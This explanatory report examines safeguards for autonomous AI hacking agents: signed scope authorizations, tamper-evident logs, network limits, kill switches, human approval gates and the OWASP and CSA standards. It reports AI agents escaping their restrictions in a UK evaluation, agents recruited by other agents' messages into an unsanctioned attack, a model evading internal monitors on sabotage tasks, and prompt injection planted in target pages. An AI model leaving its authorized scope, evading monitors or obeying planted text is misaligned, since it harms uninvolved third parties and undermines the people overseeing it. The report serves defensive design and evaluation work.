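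The rule works better for targets than for actions. A program can compare an address with a list, but it can't always determine what a request will do. A request to open someone else's order looks almost the same as a request to open your own, and on a badly built website an ordinary link may delete a record. The engineer may also want the agent to load Stripe's checkout page without attacking it, so the harness has to distinguish a normal visit from an attack on the same server.

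A valid signature doesn't show that the signer has the right to test the target. A rival of the lamp company could sign a well-formed authorization for shop.example, and the harness would enforce it. The vendor still needs to check the signer's identity and who owns the target before a test.

In the version that dos Santos tested, the client and the operator share one secret key, so either could have created the signed file. A vendor accused of attacking the wrong server could write itself a permission afterward. Dos Santos recommends using a pair of keys instead. The client signs with a private key that only it holds, and the harness checks the signature with a public key that can't create one. If the lamp company then denied ordering the test, the vendor would have much better evidence that the company had ordered it.

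### One failure in six tests

On September 18, 2026, dos Santos tested the authorization mechanism in NeuroSploit, the open-source hacking tool he develops. These tests don't need an AI model, because they check ordinary code that should respond the same way each time.

| Test | Correct response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Valid authorization | Accept | Accepted |
| Altered authorization | Refuse | Refused |
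| Authorization signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired authorization | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
| Unauthorized host in the local settings | Remove from scope | Removed |
| Main target outside the authorization | Refuse | Scanned |

In the last test, the tool began reconnaissance on a target that the authorization didn't cover and logged the start of the engagement as allowed. The code removed unauthorized systems from the agents' scope but never checked the address the operator had entered as the main target. This gap is serious because mistyping an address is one of the simplest ways to attack a stranger.

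Dos Santos calls fixing this mistake the first thing his tool needs and gives NeuroSploit only partial credit for enforcing authorization. He found it by deliberately trying something the tool should refuse. A demonstration in which the agent stays on its permitted website could not have revealed it.

The five correct responses cover a fairly small part of the problem. He has planned but not yet completed tests for redirects from an approved site to an unapproved one, domain names that start pointing to a different server during a run, and unusual ways of writing an internet address. These tests matter because a name can pass the check and then lead to another company's machine.

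He also has not published a full attack with the whole mechanism switched on. His archived run against a practice website scheduled 245 agents and produced 27 findings in about three and a half hours, but its records include neither a signed authorization nor a log of actions. The tests show that most of the authorization code works in isolation, but it is still unknown whether it works when hundreds of agents write their own commands.

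Few research tools seem to have even a signed scope. Dos Santos compared NeuroSploit with four other tools, including PentestGPT and Cochise, and found no description of a signed scope in the papers and code he examined for them. He notes that the feature could still exist in code he didn't review. Commercial vendors may have something similar, and a buyer can ask to see the agent refuse an unauthorized main target before signing up.

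### A log that is hard to rewrite

If Stripe complains about a test, the lamp company needs to know exactly what the agent did. An ordinary log may not be reliable evidence, because the vendor that keeps it could delete an embarrassing entry.

The design in dos Santos's paper links the log entries with a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

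**hᵢ = H(rᵢ ∥ hᵢ₋₁)**

Here *rᵢ* is entry number *i*, *H* calculates the fingerprint, and ∥ joins two pieces of data. Suppose someone changes entry 57, in which the agent contacted Stripe. The entry's fingerprint and its link to entry 58 no longer match. Deleting or moving the entry also breaks the chain. NeuroSploit passed tests of changes, deletions and reordering. It also records the actions it refuses, which can show that an agent kept trying to leave its scope, even if it never succeeded.

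A vendor that controls the whole log can change entry 57 and recalculate every fingerprint after it, and the new chain would look sound. To guard against this, the harness must regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere the vendor can't alter it, such as a trusted timestamping service or a public log. Or the harness could email one to the lamp company every ten minutes. If the vendor later rewrote the entry about Stripe, its new chain wouldn't match the fingerprints in the company's inbox. NeuroSploit's design includes this step, but its implementation doesn't.

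Even with outside copies, a log proves only that nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them. If a command starts a second program that makes its own connections, the harness may record the command and miss the connections. A dishonest vendor could also leave an action out from the start. Stripe's traffic records are the best check for missing entries because the vendor doesn't control them.

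The log also does not prevent an agent from attacking the wrong target, but it is useful afterward, when the parties dispute whether the agent ignored its limits or the customer set them wrongly. Under many vendor contracts, the answer determines who pays.

### Limits on network traffic

A harness that inspects each command may not detect everything the command does. A firewall around the machine that runs the agent is a useful second barrier because it checks the connections themselves. It can allow traffic to the authorized server and block the rest, even when the harness fails to flag a command.

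Strict blocking is awkward because an agent needs to reach the company that hosts its model, and it may need to download tools or look up published flaws. The UK test shows how an agent can use that access to escape its restrictions. It is safer to install the tools beforehand and have a separate service, outside the agent's control, fetch anything else it needs.

A firewall that filters by network address also can't distinguish between websites that share a server. The lamp shop and a florist may use the same address, so allowing one allows both. In that case the harness has to check the website's name in each request as well. If the shop moves to a new host during the test, the old host may give the shop's former address to another customer, and an outdated list could then let the agent attack that customer.

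The vendor's firewall cannot detect connections the agent makes from a server it has taken over. Suppose the agent takes control of the lamp shop's server and uses it to reach the warehouse company's stock system. The shop may already have an open connection to the warehouse for checking deliveries. Only the agent's permitted traffic to the shop passes through the vendor's firewall. To block this route, the lamp company would have to restrict its own server during the test, or the vendor would have to stop the agent when it gains control.

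All of this assumes the barrier is set up correctly. Irregular's models were supposed to have no internet access. Before every run, a vendor can easily test the barrier by having a simple program on the agent's machine try to reach one of the vendor's own servers that the barrier should block. If the connection succeeds, the run shouldn't start.

### Stopping a run

In the UK test, containment was much faster than detection. The evaluation started on July 25, and the institute noticed unusual data transfers on July 28. OpenAI reports that the institute then stopped the related runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. A stop switch has no effect until a person or program decides to use it, and here the activity may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

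An hour is also a long time for an agent, since one that sends ten requests a second will send 36,000 in that time. A commercial service therefore needs triggers that stop the agent automatically, such as a connection to an unlisted address or a sudden slowdown in the shop's responses. A phone call from Stripe should also stop it, but the agent may have done its damage before anyone at Stripe knows whom to call.

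The switch has to act on the software and the network, because the model can continue despite a message asking it to stop. The harness can end the agent's processes, the firewall can cut its connections, and the customer can cancel the test passwords. If the authorization is signed, the customer can also withdraw permission for the engagement. Dos Santos proposes keeping a list of revoked authorizations and having authorizations expire quickly in case a revocation doesn't get through.

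A short-lived authorization protects the lamp company even if its connection to the vendor fails, which would make a stop button useless. If the authorization lasts five minutes and the company's system renews it automatically, the agent stops within five minutes of the last renewal. The disadvantage is that a brief network problem can interrupt a legitimate test.

OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools. Inside the company, the monitoring system pages staff who can halt the work, according to Astra's system card. But the card also reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers instruct it to. An alarm that relies on the model's written reasoning could therefore miss some actions outside the authorized targets, while an alarm on network traffic doesn't depend on what the model reveals.

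Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. GPT-5.6 Sol had opened accounts with outside companies, which would remain after its process ended. In the lamp shop, a sudden stop could leave behind a test account, an uploaded file or a program running on the server. The vendor should use the log to list whatever the agent created and remove it. For some changes, letting the agent finish a cleanup step may be safer than stopping it immediately, unless the agent itself is the problem.

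### Caps on destructive actions

An agent can do a lot of harm without leaving the authorized server. The lamp company gave permission to attack its database, but it still wants the database intact after the test.

NeuroSploit's limits include read-only areas, forbidden kinds of request and a maximum speed. For industrial equipment, dos Santos adds up scores for the action, the equipment, the communication protocol, the privileges involved and how far the damage could spread. The tool forbids commands that would disrupt the equipment but allows the agent to read settings, since most findings on such systems come from reading. For example, an agent can leave a pump running and still show that an intruder could reach its controls.

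These caps depend on predicting what a command will do. The engineer excluded /admin/delete because she knew about it, but the shop may have another page with a harmless name that also deletes records. Even a read request can bring down a system that nobody has touched for years. Testing on a copy first and having a person approve unfamiliar actions both help catch such surprises.

Rate limits need to apply to the whole engagement. If each worker agent may send an online shop ten requests a second and 40 agents run at once, the shop can receive 400 requests a second and may go down even though every agent obeyed its cap. The vendor also has to count traffic from other tests that reaches the same server, such as when two businesses on shared hosting order tests for the same night.

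A vendor could also be tempted to loosen the caps if they made its reports look less alarming. Dos Santos's separate ratings for demonstrated and possible damage remove much of that temptation, because the agent can stop after reading one test order and the report can still rate the damage that was possible.

### Text planted by a hostile target

An intruder who has already broken into the lamp shop can leave text in its pages or files for the agent to read. The intruder might write that the customer has extended the test to the warehouse company's server, or that the order system is fragile and the agent should leave it alone. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

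Rahul Dev T Y and Nath argue that safeguards designed for chatbots are poorly suited to hacking agents. Those safeguards depend on human supervision, trusted input and text-only output. A hacking agent works through many steps without supervision, takes input from systems that an adversary may control, and turns its output directly into commands. It may also store what it has read for later use or pass it to other agents, so one misleading page can affect agents that never saw it.

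The Hugging Face attack involved a related weakness, although the messages came from other agents, not the target. METR describes how a typical agent came across the unsanctioned message board and then joined the attack. Those messages were apparently enough to draw it far outside its assignment.

Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%, according to the system card. The remaining 0.21% still matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, a hostile website that made 100 independent attempts would have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker's chance might be higher if they can study the agent's responses and adjust the text, or lower if they know nothing about the agent.

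Planted text can lead the model to attempt an attack on the warehouse company, but the admission rule limits the effect because the text can't add the warehouse to a signed authorization. A check outside the model, such as the comparison with a secret string in the lamp shop's test order, also makes it hard for the text to produce a false finding. Dos Santos says this reduces the danger but doesn't eliminate it, because the text can still influence what the agent does next, and NeuroSploit only partly confines the commands that agents write.

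An intruder can still influence the agent a good deal inside the permitted scope. He could lead it into thousands of worthless pages until its paid time runs out, or steer it away from the flaw through which he got in. The lamp company would then receive a clean report, along with a signed authorization and an intact log, from an agent that had never left shop.example.

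## Controls the customer operates and what they can prevent

The lamp company can decide which of its staff may start a test, make the agent ask before risky steps, give it passwords that expire soon, and read the log afterward. AWS and XBOW document many such controls, but their documentation doesn't show how many customers use them.

### Who may start a test

AWS's *Enable penetration test* describes a setup divided between two roles. An administrator proves control of each domain, connects any private network, and chooses where to keep passwords and logs. The engineer who sets up the test can select only domains that an administrator has verified. At the lamp company, the engineer couldn't aim the agent at the payroll system until a second person had verified its address.

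This arrangement limits which targets the engineer can attack, but not when. After the administrator has verified shop.example, the engineer can start an attack on a Friday evening by pressing "Create and execute". According to AWS, one verification also covers every subdomain. If help.shop.example leads to a support desk that the lamp company rents from a supplier, the engineer can add it as a target without asking the supplier.

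A stricter company can require a colleague to approve each run after checking the target, the hours and who will be on call. The check might take ten minutes, but waiting for the colleague could take a day. That delay is a problem for a company that wants a test after every software release, so it might let one approval cover repeated tests of the same target for a month. The control fails if the same person requests and approves the run, as may happen in a small firm, or if the approver accepts requests without checking them.

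The company should also restrict who can read the reports, because a dishonest employee could break in using the findings alone. AWS says that users with access to its web application can create, manage and view tests. A company that gives 30 developers access so that they can order tests may therefore also be showing them how to break into its shop.

### Approval before risky actions

An approval gate pauses the agent before an action so that a person can allow or refuse it. AWS warns in its general guidance that sending every action to a person, regardless of risk, leads to rubber-stamping. It recommends showing reviewers the agent's reasons and the possible consequences, setting a time limit, and naming a backup reviewer.

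AWS's own hacking agent relies on supervision instead. The customer can't preview its plan, which changes as the agent explores, but can watch the log and stop the run. XBOW's *Monitor assessment* describes a similar dashboard with buttons to pause or cancel. Supervision takes less time than a gate, but the agent keeps acting until someone stops it. A person watching the lamp shop's test would probably learn that the agent had deleted an order too late to prevent it.

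Approval gates take up a lot of time. If an agent needs 400 approvals in an eight-hour day, it interrupts someone every 72 seconds on average. Suppose four of those actions would do serious damage. Two studies give some idea of how many a reviewer would catch.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each judge 12 requests from an AI agent doing office work. Half the requests broke the user's instructions. One group saw only a short description of the action, while others saw progressively more evidence. The fullest display also stated what the action would lead to and linked that statement to the earlier steps behind it.

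Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers using a coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The table applies these rates to the 400 approvals, assuming the reviewer judges each action independently. The times are approximate because they are the median time per decision multiplied by 400.

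| Kind of review | Dangerous actions approved | Time for 400 approvals | Expected number approved out of four | Chance of approving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 1.8 hours | 2.2 | 96% |
| Full log in time order | 32.5% | 4.3 hours | 1.3 | 79% |
| Statement of consequences | 24.2% | 3.7 hours | 1.0 | 67% |
| Coding prompts, average | 86.4% | Not reported | 3.5 | Over 99.9% |
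| Coding prompts, after 50 or more | About 95% | Not reported | 3.8 | Over 99.9% |

Even with the best display, a reviewer would spend almost half the day on approvals and let through a dangerous action on two days out of three. The study was also small, so that display's advantage over the full log could be due to chance.

Real reviewers might do worse than Hossain's volunteers, who made only 12 decisions, half of them on bad requests. Someone who sees one bad request in 100 has less reason to be suspicious. But real reviewers might be more careful than Anthropic's testers, who weren't working on their own projects and so had less to lose from a careless click. Neither study involved a penetration test, where even a harmless command can look like an attack.

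Anthropic published its results to explain why it was replacing most prompts in Claude Code with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that people can't safely approve actions every few steps, but he points out that 11% of the commands still got through. Adding the human reviewers back would barely have helped, since they caught only six commands that the check had allowed.

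Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that many people stop reading the prompts. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of them, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so the 97% doesn't by itself prove carelessness. But software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information; some cases involved both.

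Approving an agent's actions takes skill as well as attention. Happe and colleagues warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the expertise to notice its mistakes, and may approve a destructive action because the model labels it safe. An engineer who has never broken into a server by hand would have trouble judging whether an exploit might crash it.

### Fewer and better approvals

The obvious remedy is to ask a person to approve fewer actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a filter that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, built for coding agents. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. At the same rate, the lamp company's 400 approvals would fall to 40, which would take about 22 minutes to review with the best display in Hossain's study. The filter would work only if it included the four dangerous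 actions in those 40.

People may still approve what the filter sends them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money and deleting things. The share of unrequested actions this group blocked was 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action separately.

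The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and people approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The lamp company should therefore use "never" for anything it can rule out beforehand, such as changing a real order, and save "ask" for the few decisions that depend on circumstances.

Approving stages may also work better than approving commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must concern a plan's quality rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans. The lamp company could approve the mapping of its shop, then the first break-in, then any move to another machine. It would make three decisions instead of hundreds, although each would cover many commands that nobody had seen.

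A series of reasonable approvals can add up to something the company forbade. Suppose the agent asks to read some test orders, save its results in a file and send the file to the company's ticketing system. Each request looks harmless, but the file contains 5,000 real customers' addresses because the agent also copied an old database backup. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. Their monitor tracks what went into each file so that the reviewer can see it before the agent sends anything. But when a violation depended on a link across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether they saw the monitor's summary or the ordinary log.

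Refusing a command can also fail if the agent finds another command with the same effect. The company needs to forbid the result, such as customer data leaving the test network, and enforce the ban with a firewall or other software outside the model.

### Test logins and test copies

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen password remains useful. An AWS customer can connect a small program that supplies a login when the agent needs one. The lamp company's program could create a new shopper account for each test and delete it afterward.

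Somebody has to write and maintain that program, and the password has to last as long as the test. XBOW pauses a run if the customer changes the test account's password partway through, so a login that expires every hour is impractical for a test that takes most of a day. Expiry also doesn't affect passwords the agent discovers, such as one a developer left in a file two years ago, so the customer has to change those itself.

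AWS warns that its agent may send credentials and other test data to outside sites the customer has told it to visit, such as a login provider. This is a good reason never to reuse a real employee's password for a test.

A test copy protects the live shop from the agent's mistakes. AWS's agent uses tools from Kali Linux, a collection of hacking software, and some of them may change data or settings. AWS recommends a separate copy with configuration and security controls similar to the live system's, but with no customer data and no passwords that work on the live system.

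The lamp company would have to pay for a second server, make up realistic customers and update the copy whenever the shop changes. The updates are easy to neglect, and after six months the agent may be testing a copy that no longer matches the live shop. The copy can also still be connected to live services. If a developer leaves the live Stripe key in its settings, a test purchase charges a real card. If it still uses the live mail server, the agent's password-reset attempts send thousands of messages to real customers.

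### Alerts, spending limits and logs

A realistic attack should set off the customer's alarms, and security staff who haven't been warned may spend hours responding to the test as if it were real. XBOW lets the customer add a header, a labelled line of text, containing a secret random value to each web request. The customer's web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests, can then let the agent through. XBOW notes that the header also makes the test traffic easy to find in logs.

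The company could instead admit all traffic from XBOW's internet addresses or turn the firewall off during the test. XBOW considers the header more precise and a disabled firewall suitable only for test environments. But anyone who learns the header's secret value can also get past the firewall, including an employee who wants to hide an attack among the test traffic. The security staff should label alerts from the test instead of silencing them, and change the secret value after every test. They can also learn from test attacks that don't trigger an alert.

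Spending limits are easy to set up. A budget of $1,500 buys 30 task-hours from AWS, so a thief with the engineer's login couldn't run the agent for weeks. A limit on working time is safer than a dollar limit, which wouldn't restrict the free task-hours that AWS gives new customers. Neither limit prevents quick harm, because opening a stranger's order takes one request. A tight budget can also end a legitimate test before it finds the serious flaws.

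According to XBOW's *Troubleshooting assessments*, XBOW also pauses a run that can't make meaningful progress, so that the customer doesn't pay for useless attacks. This does little to prevent misuse, since a successful attack on the wrong system counts as progress and wouldn't trigger the pause.

Reading a complete log would take far too long, so the lamp company needs to search it for addresses outside the scope, new accounts, large downloads, and tests that began at odd hours. Someone other than the person who ordered the test should do the search. A reviewer may find a problem this way but can't undo what the agent has already done. The log is also a risk if it contains passwords and shoppers' details, which is why the Cloud Security Alliance recommends masking sensitive personal data in logs and reports.

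### The controls against the five routes

These controls were mostly designed for a company that wants to test its own systems safely. The table shows how well they work against someone who wants to misuse the agent.

| Route | Effect of the customer's controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| False identity | None | The criminal is the customer and operates every control |
| Customer misuse | None if the company's leaders want the attack; some if one manager acts alone | A second approver helps only if that person is honest and looks |
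| Account misuse by an outsider | Limits it | A stolen engineer's login can't verify a new target, and time limits stop long runs, but the thief may be able to read old reports |
| Account misuse by an employee | Limits it | Separate roles, restricted reports and log reviews make it harder to act alone; an administrator can get around many of them |
| Vendor breach | Reduces the damage | Expired logins and invented shoppers are worthless to a thief, but a proven flaw stays useful until the company repairs it |
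| Self-built agent | None | The attacker has no account to restrict |

Happe and colleagues call human approval "a safety measure, not a security one", since a malicious operator approves the attack. More informative approval prompts don't help, because the operator already knows the target belongs to someone else.

Their point applies most fully when the wrongdoer controls the approvals. If a dishonest engineer needs an honest colleague's agreement, the approval step provides some security, just as a bank may require two signatures on a large payment. It gives no protection if both people want to attack the rival, or if a criminal has opened the account and filled both roles himself. A vendor that accepts the customer's internal approval as proof of permission is trusting the party it may need to guard against.

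### What only the customer knows

There is still a good case for leaving many decisions with the customer. The vendor can't know that the lamp company's autumn sale starts tonight, that an old stock server crashes when scanned, or that a page called /sync sends orders to the warehouse. Only the customer knows how much an hour's outage would cost. A vendor that replaced the customer's judgment with standard settings would probably cause more accidents.

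This knowledge justifies letting the customer restrict a test but not add any target it likes, because knowing the lamp shop well doesn't help its engineer work out who owns a rival's server. As with a signed authorization, she could narrow the test freely but not widen it on her own word.

In XBOW's settings, the customer sorts domains into those the agent may attack, those it may only visit and those it may not contact. XBOW's *Run assessment* explains that the agent treats any unlisted domain as blocked. This default is a sensible guard against accidents, but these settings can't by themselves stop a customer who deliberately lists a rival's domain as one the agent may attack.

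### Checks that don't depend on the customer's honesty

The vendor can keep the list of permitted targets itself and add a target only after a check. AWS blocks connections to addresses that aren't on the test's lists, and requires the targets on those lists to pass its ownership check. It also monitors attempts to reach other sites and, if it detects abuse, ends every test running in the account. A false alarm could cause an honest customer to lose a night of testing. That seems acceptable for the sake of stopping dishonest customers, although they may still come back under other names.

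The target's owner can also confirm the test by passing an ownership check like AWS's. Aikido's *Domain Verification* describes a similar check. Pensar also sells automated tests, and its *Verifying Domains* lists protecting others from unauthorized testing as one reason for verification. These checks can fail. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (2026) reports that a researcher made one fail.

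The vendor could get stronger confirmation by asking someone the customer didn't choose. Before attacking a server at a hosting firm, it could write to the firm's published security contact and wait for a reply. This would catch a lamp company that had passed the domain check but had no right to test its supplier's software. Waiting could delay a $1,200 test by several days, so the vendor might reserve this step for targets on shared or rented systems.

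Victims need a way to recognize the agent's traffic, and XBOW's secret header doesn't help them because only the customer can recognize its random value. A vendor could add a public label with its name, a test number and an address for complaints, and prevent the customer from removing it. Criminals could copy the label to make an attack look like a harmless test, so the recipient should confirm the number with the vendor before trusting it. The label would also alert defenders during an exercise meant to surprise them.

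Published source addresses are less conspicuous and harder to fake, because the server replies to the address that sent the request. If Stripe saw an attack from an address on XBOW's list, it would know to contact XBOW. But if an agent takes over the lamp shop's server and attacks Stripe from there, the attack will appear to come from the shop. Stripe would then complain to the lamp company or its hosting firm, and one of them would have to trace the attack to the vendor.

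A complaint helps only if it reaches someone who can stop the agent. Forwarding it to the customer, as AWS did under its 2022 policy, works well for an honest mistake but warns a dishonest customer that the victim has noticed. A hacking service should pause the run, preserve the log, and then contact the customer. It should also accept complaints from people without an account and give them a case number, so they can follow up or tell the police which test to ask about.

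An intruder hiding in the lamp shop's systems might file a false complaint to stop a test that could expose him. The vendor can limit the harm by checking the complaint against its log, which shouldn't take long if the log lists every address the agent contacted. If the complainant's server isn't listed and the agent hasn't taken over another machine, the test can resume.

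## Standards for autonomous penetration testing

A buyer can ask whether a hacking agent has a working stop switch, a scope check and a reliable log, but can seldom verify the answers before signing. In 2026, two organizations published standards that turn such questions into numbered requirements. The *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard* (2026), or APTS, covers whether a platform operates safely. It comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its list of the most serious web flaws. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), released on November 4, addresses whether anyone can rely on the platform's results.

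A service could meet one standard and fail the other. Its agent might stay within shop.example but miss half the shop's flaws, or find them all but also attack Stripe.

### OWASP's domains and tiers

Version 0.1.0 of OWASP's *APTS* has 173 requirements in eight domains, according to the project's summary. The table applies each domain to the lamp shop.

| Domain | Requirements | In a test of the lamp shop |
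|---|---|---|
| Scope enforcement | 26 | Keeping the agent on shop.example and within the agreed hours |
| Safety controls | 20 | Limiting traffic, stopping the run and undoing changes |
| Human oversight | 19 | Deciding who approves risky steps and whom the platform alerts |
| Graduated autonomy | 28 | Matching the controls to how much the agent decides by itself |
| Auditability | 20 | Recording what the agent did and why |
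| Manipulation resistance | 23 | Ignoring instructions planted in the shop's pages |
| Supply chain trust | 22 | Disclosing whose model runs the agent and keeping customers' data apart |
| Reporting | 15 | Validating findings and stating what the agent covered |

OWASP also sorts the requirements into three tiers. Tier 1 has 72 requirements, which should ensure that the platform stays in scope, stops immediately on command and keeps a record. Tier 2 adds 85, for a total of 157, and focuses on transparency and findings that outsiders can verify. Tier 3 adds the last 16, for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous agents.

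Tier 1 omits several controls that matter on a live network. Tier 2 adds a sandbox around the agent, safeguards for production databases and limits on moving from one machine to the next. It also requires vendors to notify customers of updates that change the agent's behavior, whereas Tier 1 would let a vendor switch the agent to a new model without telling them.

Tier 3 adds less than its name, "Comprehensive", suggests. At least 11 of its 16 requirements, including the complete audit trail for the most autonomous agents, use the word "should", which in technical standards normally marks a recommendation that a company may depart from for a good reason.

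Judging by OWASP's descriptions, none of the standard's domains is devoted to the customer's identity. A platform that perfectly enforces the scope it receives will do so even if that scope comes from a rival of the company being tested.

### Four levels of autonomy

APTS has four autonomy levels, and the titles of its requirements show what separates them:

- L1, Assisted: a person chooses the target, the technique and its settings, and the agent carries out one technique at a time.
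- L2: the agent combines several techniques within one phase, such as mapping the shop, while a person watches and approves.
- L3: the agent carries out a complete attack inside fixed boundaries, using kinds of action that people approved beforehand.
- L4, Autonomous: the agent runs campaigns against many targets without intervention and can look for new ones.

Rapid7's agent, with a tester approving every active test, would be at about L2. Horizon3.ai's agent, which runs with no human in the loop, would be at L3 or L4. Astra, which sells penetration tests and took the lead in starting APTS, advises in its buyer's guide that no platform should skip a level.

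*Who Watches the Robot Hacker?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog, objects that a fixed scope conflicts with an L4 agent's freedom to discover targets. The conflict appears in OWASP's own list, which includes a Tier 1 requirement called "Immutable Scope Enforcement Architecture" and a Tier 3 recommendation called "Dynamic Scope Adjustment and Target Discovery". A vendor could reconcile the two by setting an outer boundary that the agent cannot move and letting it discover targets only inside that boundary. The agent could then add a forgotten page on the shop's server but not the warehouse company's stock system. The objection is right if "dynamic" means anything looser than this.

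Other scales use different categories. Securify's *COAST* proposes a scale for security tools in general and discusses what a rule such as "automated tools are permitted" authorizes. The Cloud Security Alliance gives separate ratings for how independently the agent works and how people collaborate with it. A contract that mentions a level of autonomy should therefore name the scale it uses.

### Three requirements and how to check them

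Requirement SE-001, in the scope domain, covers how the rules of engagement are specified and validated. According to a review of changes proposed by the contributor Hinotoi-agent (2026), the verification for SE-001 refers to YAML, JSON and XML, which are common formats for structured files. The platform therefore needs rules that software can read, not just a paragraph in a contract. A reviewer could test this by submitting a file with no end time or a malformed address and checking whether the platform still starts.

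SC-009, in the safety domain, requires a kill switch. OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a non-binding guide for vendors, divides the stop into two phases. The agent stops taking new actions within 5 seconds, though requests already under way may finish. The platform cuts every connection within 60 seconds. An agent that sends ten requests a second could send about 50 more before the first phase ends. The guide recommends drills before an engagement. A reviewer could trigger the kill switch during a practice run and time both phases from the target's own traffic records.

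AR-001, in the auditability domain, requires a structured log of events. When somebody uses the kill switch, the log should show the time, what triggered the stop and which operator was responsible. Under the guide, a logging failure must not delay the stop. The reviewer can check this by repeating the drill with logging broken and seeing whether the agent still halts on time.

Other requirements are harder to meet or leave more room for interpretation. SC-020 requires an allowlist outside the model, so that software checks each proposed action before it runs. According to the guide, a tool that accepts arbitrary commands "collapses the allowlist into whatever the model decides to run". Many hacking agents have such a tool because they write and run their own code. Since SC-020 is in Tier 1, a vendor with such an agent has to restrict those commands or interpret the requirement loosely.

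SC-007, in Tier 2, asks for a running risk score that fades with time. The guide suggests this formula:

**current risk = base risk × e^(−λt)**

Here *t* is the number of hours since a risky action, and λ sets how fast the action's score fades. The guide recommends a λ of 0.1 for ordinary systems and 0.05 for sensitive ones. After four hours, an action with a score of 10 would still count for 6.7 on an ordinary system and 8.2 on a sensitive one. At the ordinary rate, the score takes about seven hours to halve. But the same entry gives an example in which an action's weight halves after five minutes. A vendor could follow either suggestion, and an agent whose score fades within minutes could take many more risky actions before reaching the limit that halts it.

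The guide's timetable also lets vendors add the sandbox too late. They must build the kill switch and the allowlist before any test, but can add the sandbox at some point during their first three engagements. Yet the guide calls the sandbox's limit on outgoing connections "the single most load-bearing control". After the break-in at Hugging Face, vendors have little excuse for testing even their first customer without a sandbox.

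### The seven dimensions of a reliable result

The Cloud Security Alliance starts from the position of an auditor who must decide how far to trust a report. APAS divides the quality of a test into seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the lamp company should be able to learn |
|---|---|
| Coverage fidelity | Which parts of the shop the agent tested, partly tested or skipped |
| Finding validity | Whether the reported flaws are real and as serious as stated |
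| Evidence traceability | Whether each claim leads back to a protected record |
| Remediation usability | Whether its developers can work out what to fix |
| Retestability | Whether somebody can check the fix later |
| Process integrity | Whether the agent kept to its scope and the vendor disclosed any human help |
| Agent integrity | Whether the agent resisted, detected and disclosed attempts to manipulate it |

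The Alliance forbids combining the seven into one score, so a vendor can't make up for poor coverage with well-written findings. It also forbids treating greater autonomy, a benchmark result or a short list of flaws as a sign of quality.

### Confirmed findings

An anomaly that nobody has checked is an observation. It becomes a validated finding when the agent demonstrates the flaw, and a confirmed finding when an evaluator reproduces it from written steps without relying on the agent's account. For the lamp shop, the evaluator would sign in as the first test shopper, request order 10482 and check whether the second shopper's address appears.

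This standard is stricter than the vendors' own checks. XBOW's deterministic code and AWS's validation agents are part of the system under evaluation, so a flaw that only they have checked stays at the "validated" level. Agreement between two of a vendor's models is even weaker evidence if neither has contacted the target again. Most of the stronger claims also require evidence from a channel that the agent doesn't solely control, such as a recording made on the target's network.

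When an attack is too destructive to repeat or works only once, the evaluator may accept a recording of the original attack if its custody is documented from the moment of capture. The report must label the finding as a single capture, and nobody may advertise it as independently reproduced.

The Alliance's rule for access-control flaws appears to contain a drafting mistake. It requires evidence that the same request succeeds for an unauthorized user and fails for an authorized one. In the lamp shop, that would mean showing that the second shopper can't open her own order, which has nothing to do with the flaw. The drafters presumably wanted proof that the server refuses the request from someone, such as a visitor who hasn't logged in. The rule needs correcting before evaluators use it, because access-control flaws are among the most common in web applications.

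Vendors also have to state what share of their reported findings were wrong, counting false alarms separately from real flaws whose severity they exaggerated. Few vendors publish this figure.

A retest has to replay the recorded steps, because an agent that explores the shop again and fails to find the flaw hasn't proved that anyone fixed it. A label such as AWS's "Resolved" would satisfy this rule only if it were based on such a replay.

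### Coverage against an independent baseline

Suppose the lamp shop has 200 endpoints. The agent finds 120 of them and tests 114. Its coverage is 95% when measured against the endpoints it found, but 57% when measured against an independent list of all 200.

| | Agent's own list | Independent list |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoints on the list | 120 | 200 |
| Endpoints tested | 114 | 114 |
| Coverage | 114 ÷ 120 = 95% | 114 ÷ 200 = 57% |

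The agent can score higher on its own figure by discovering less. If it had never discovered the six endpoints it failed to test, it would have scored 100%, while the independent figure would have stayed at 57%. For its stronger claims, the Alliance therefore requires a list that doesn't come only from the agent. Anything on that list that the agent didn't exercise counts as untested unless the vendor can account for it in another way, such as an agreed exclusion.

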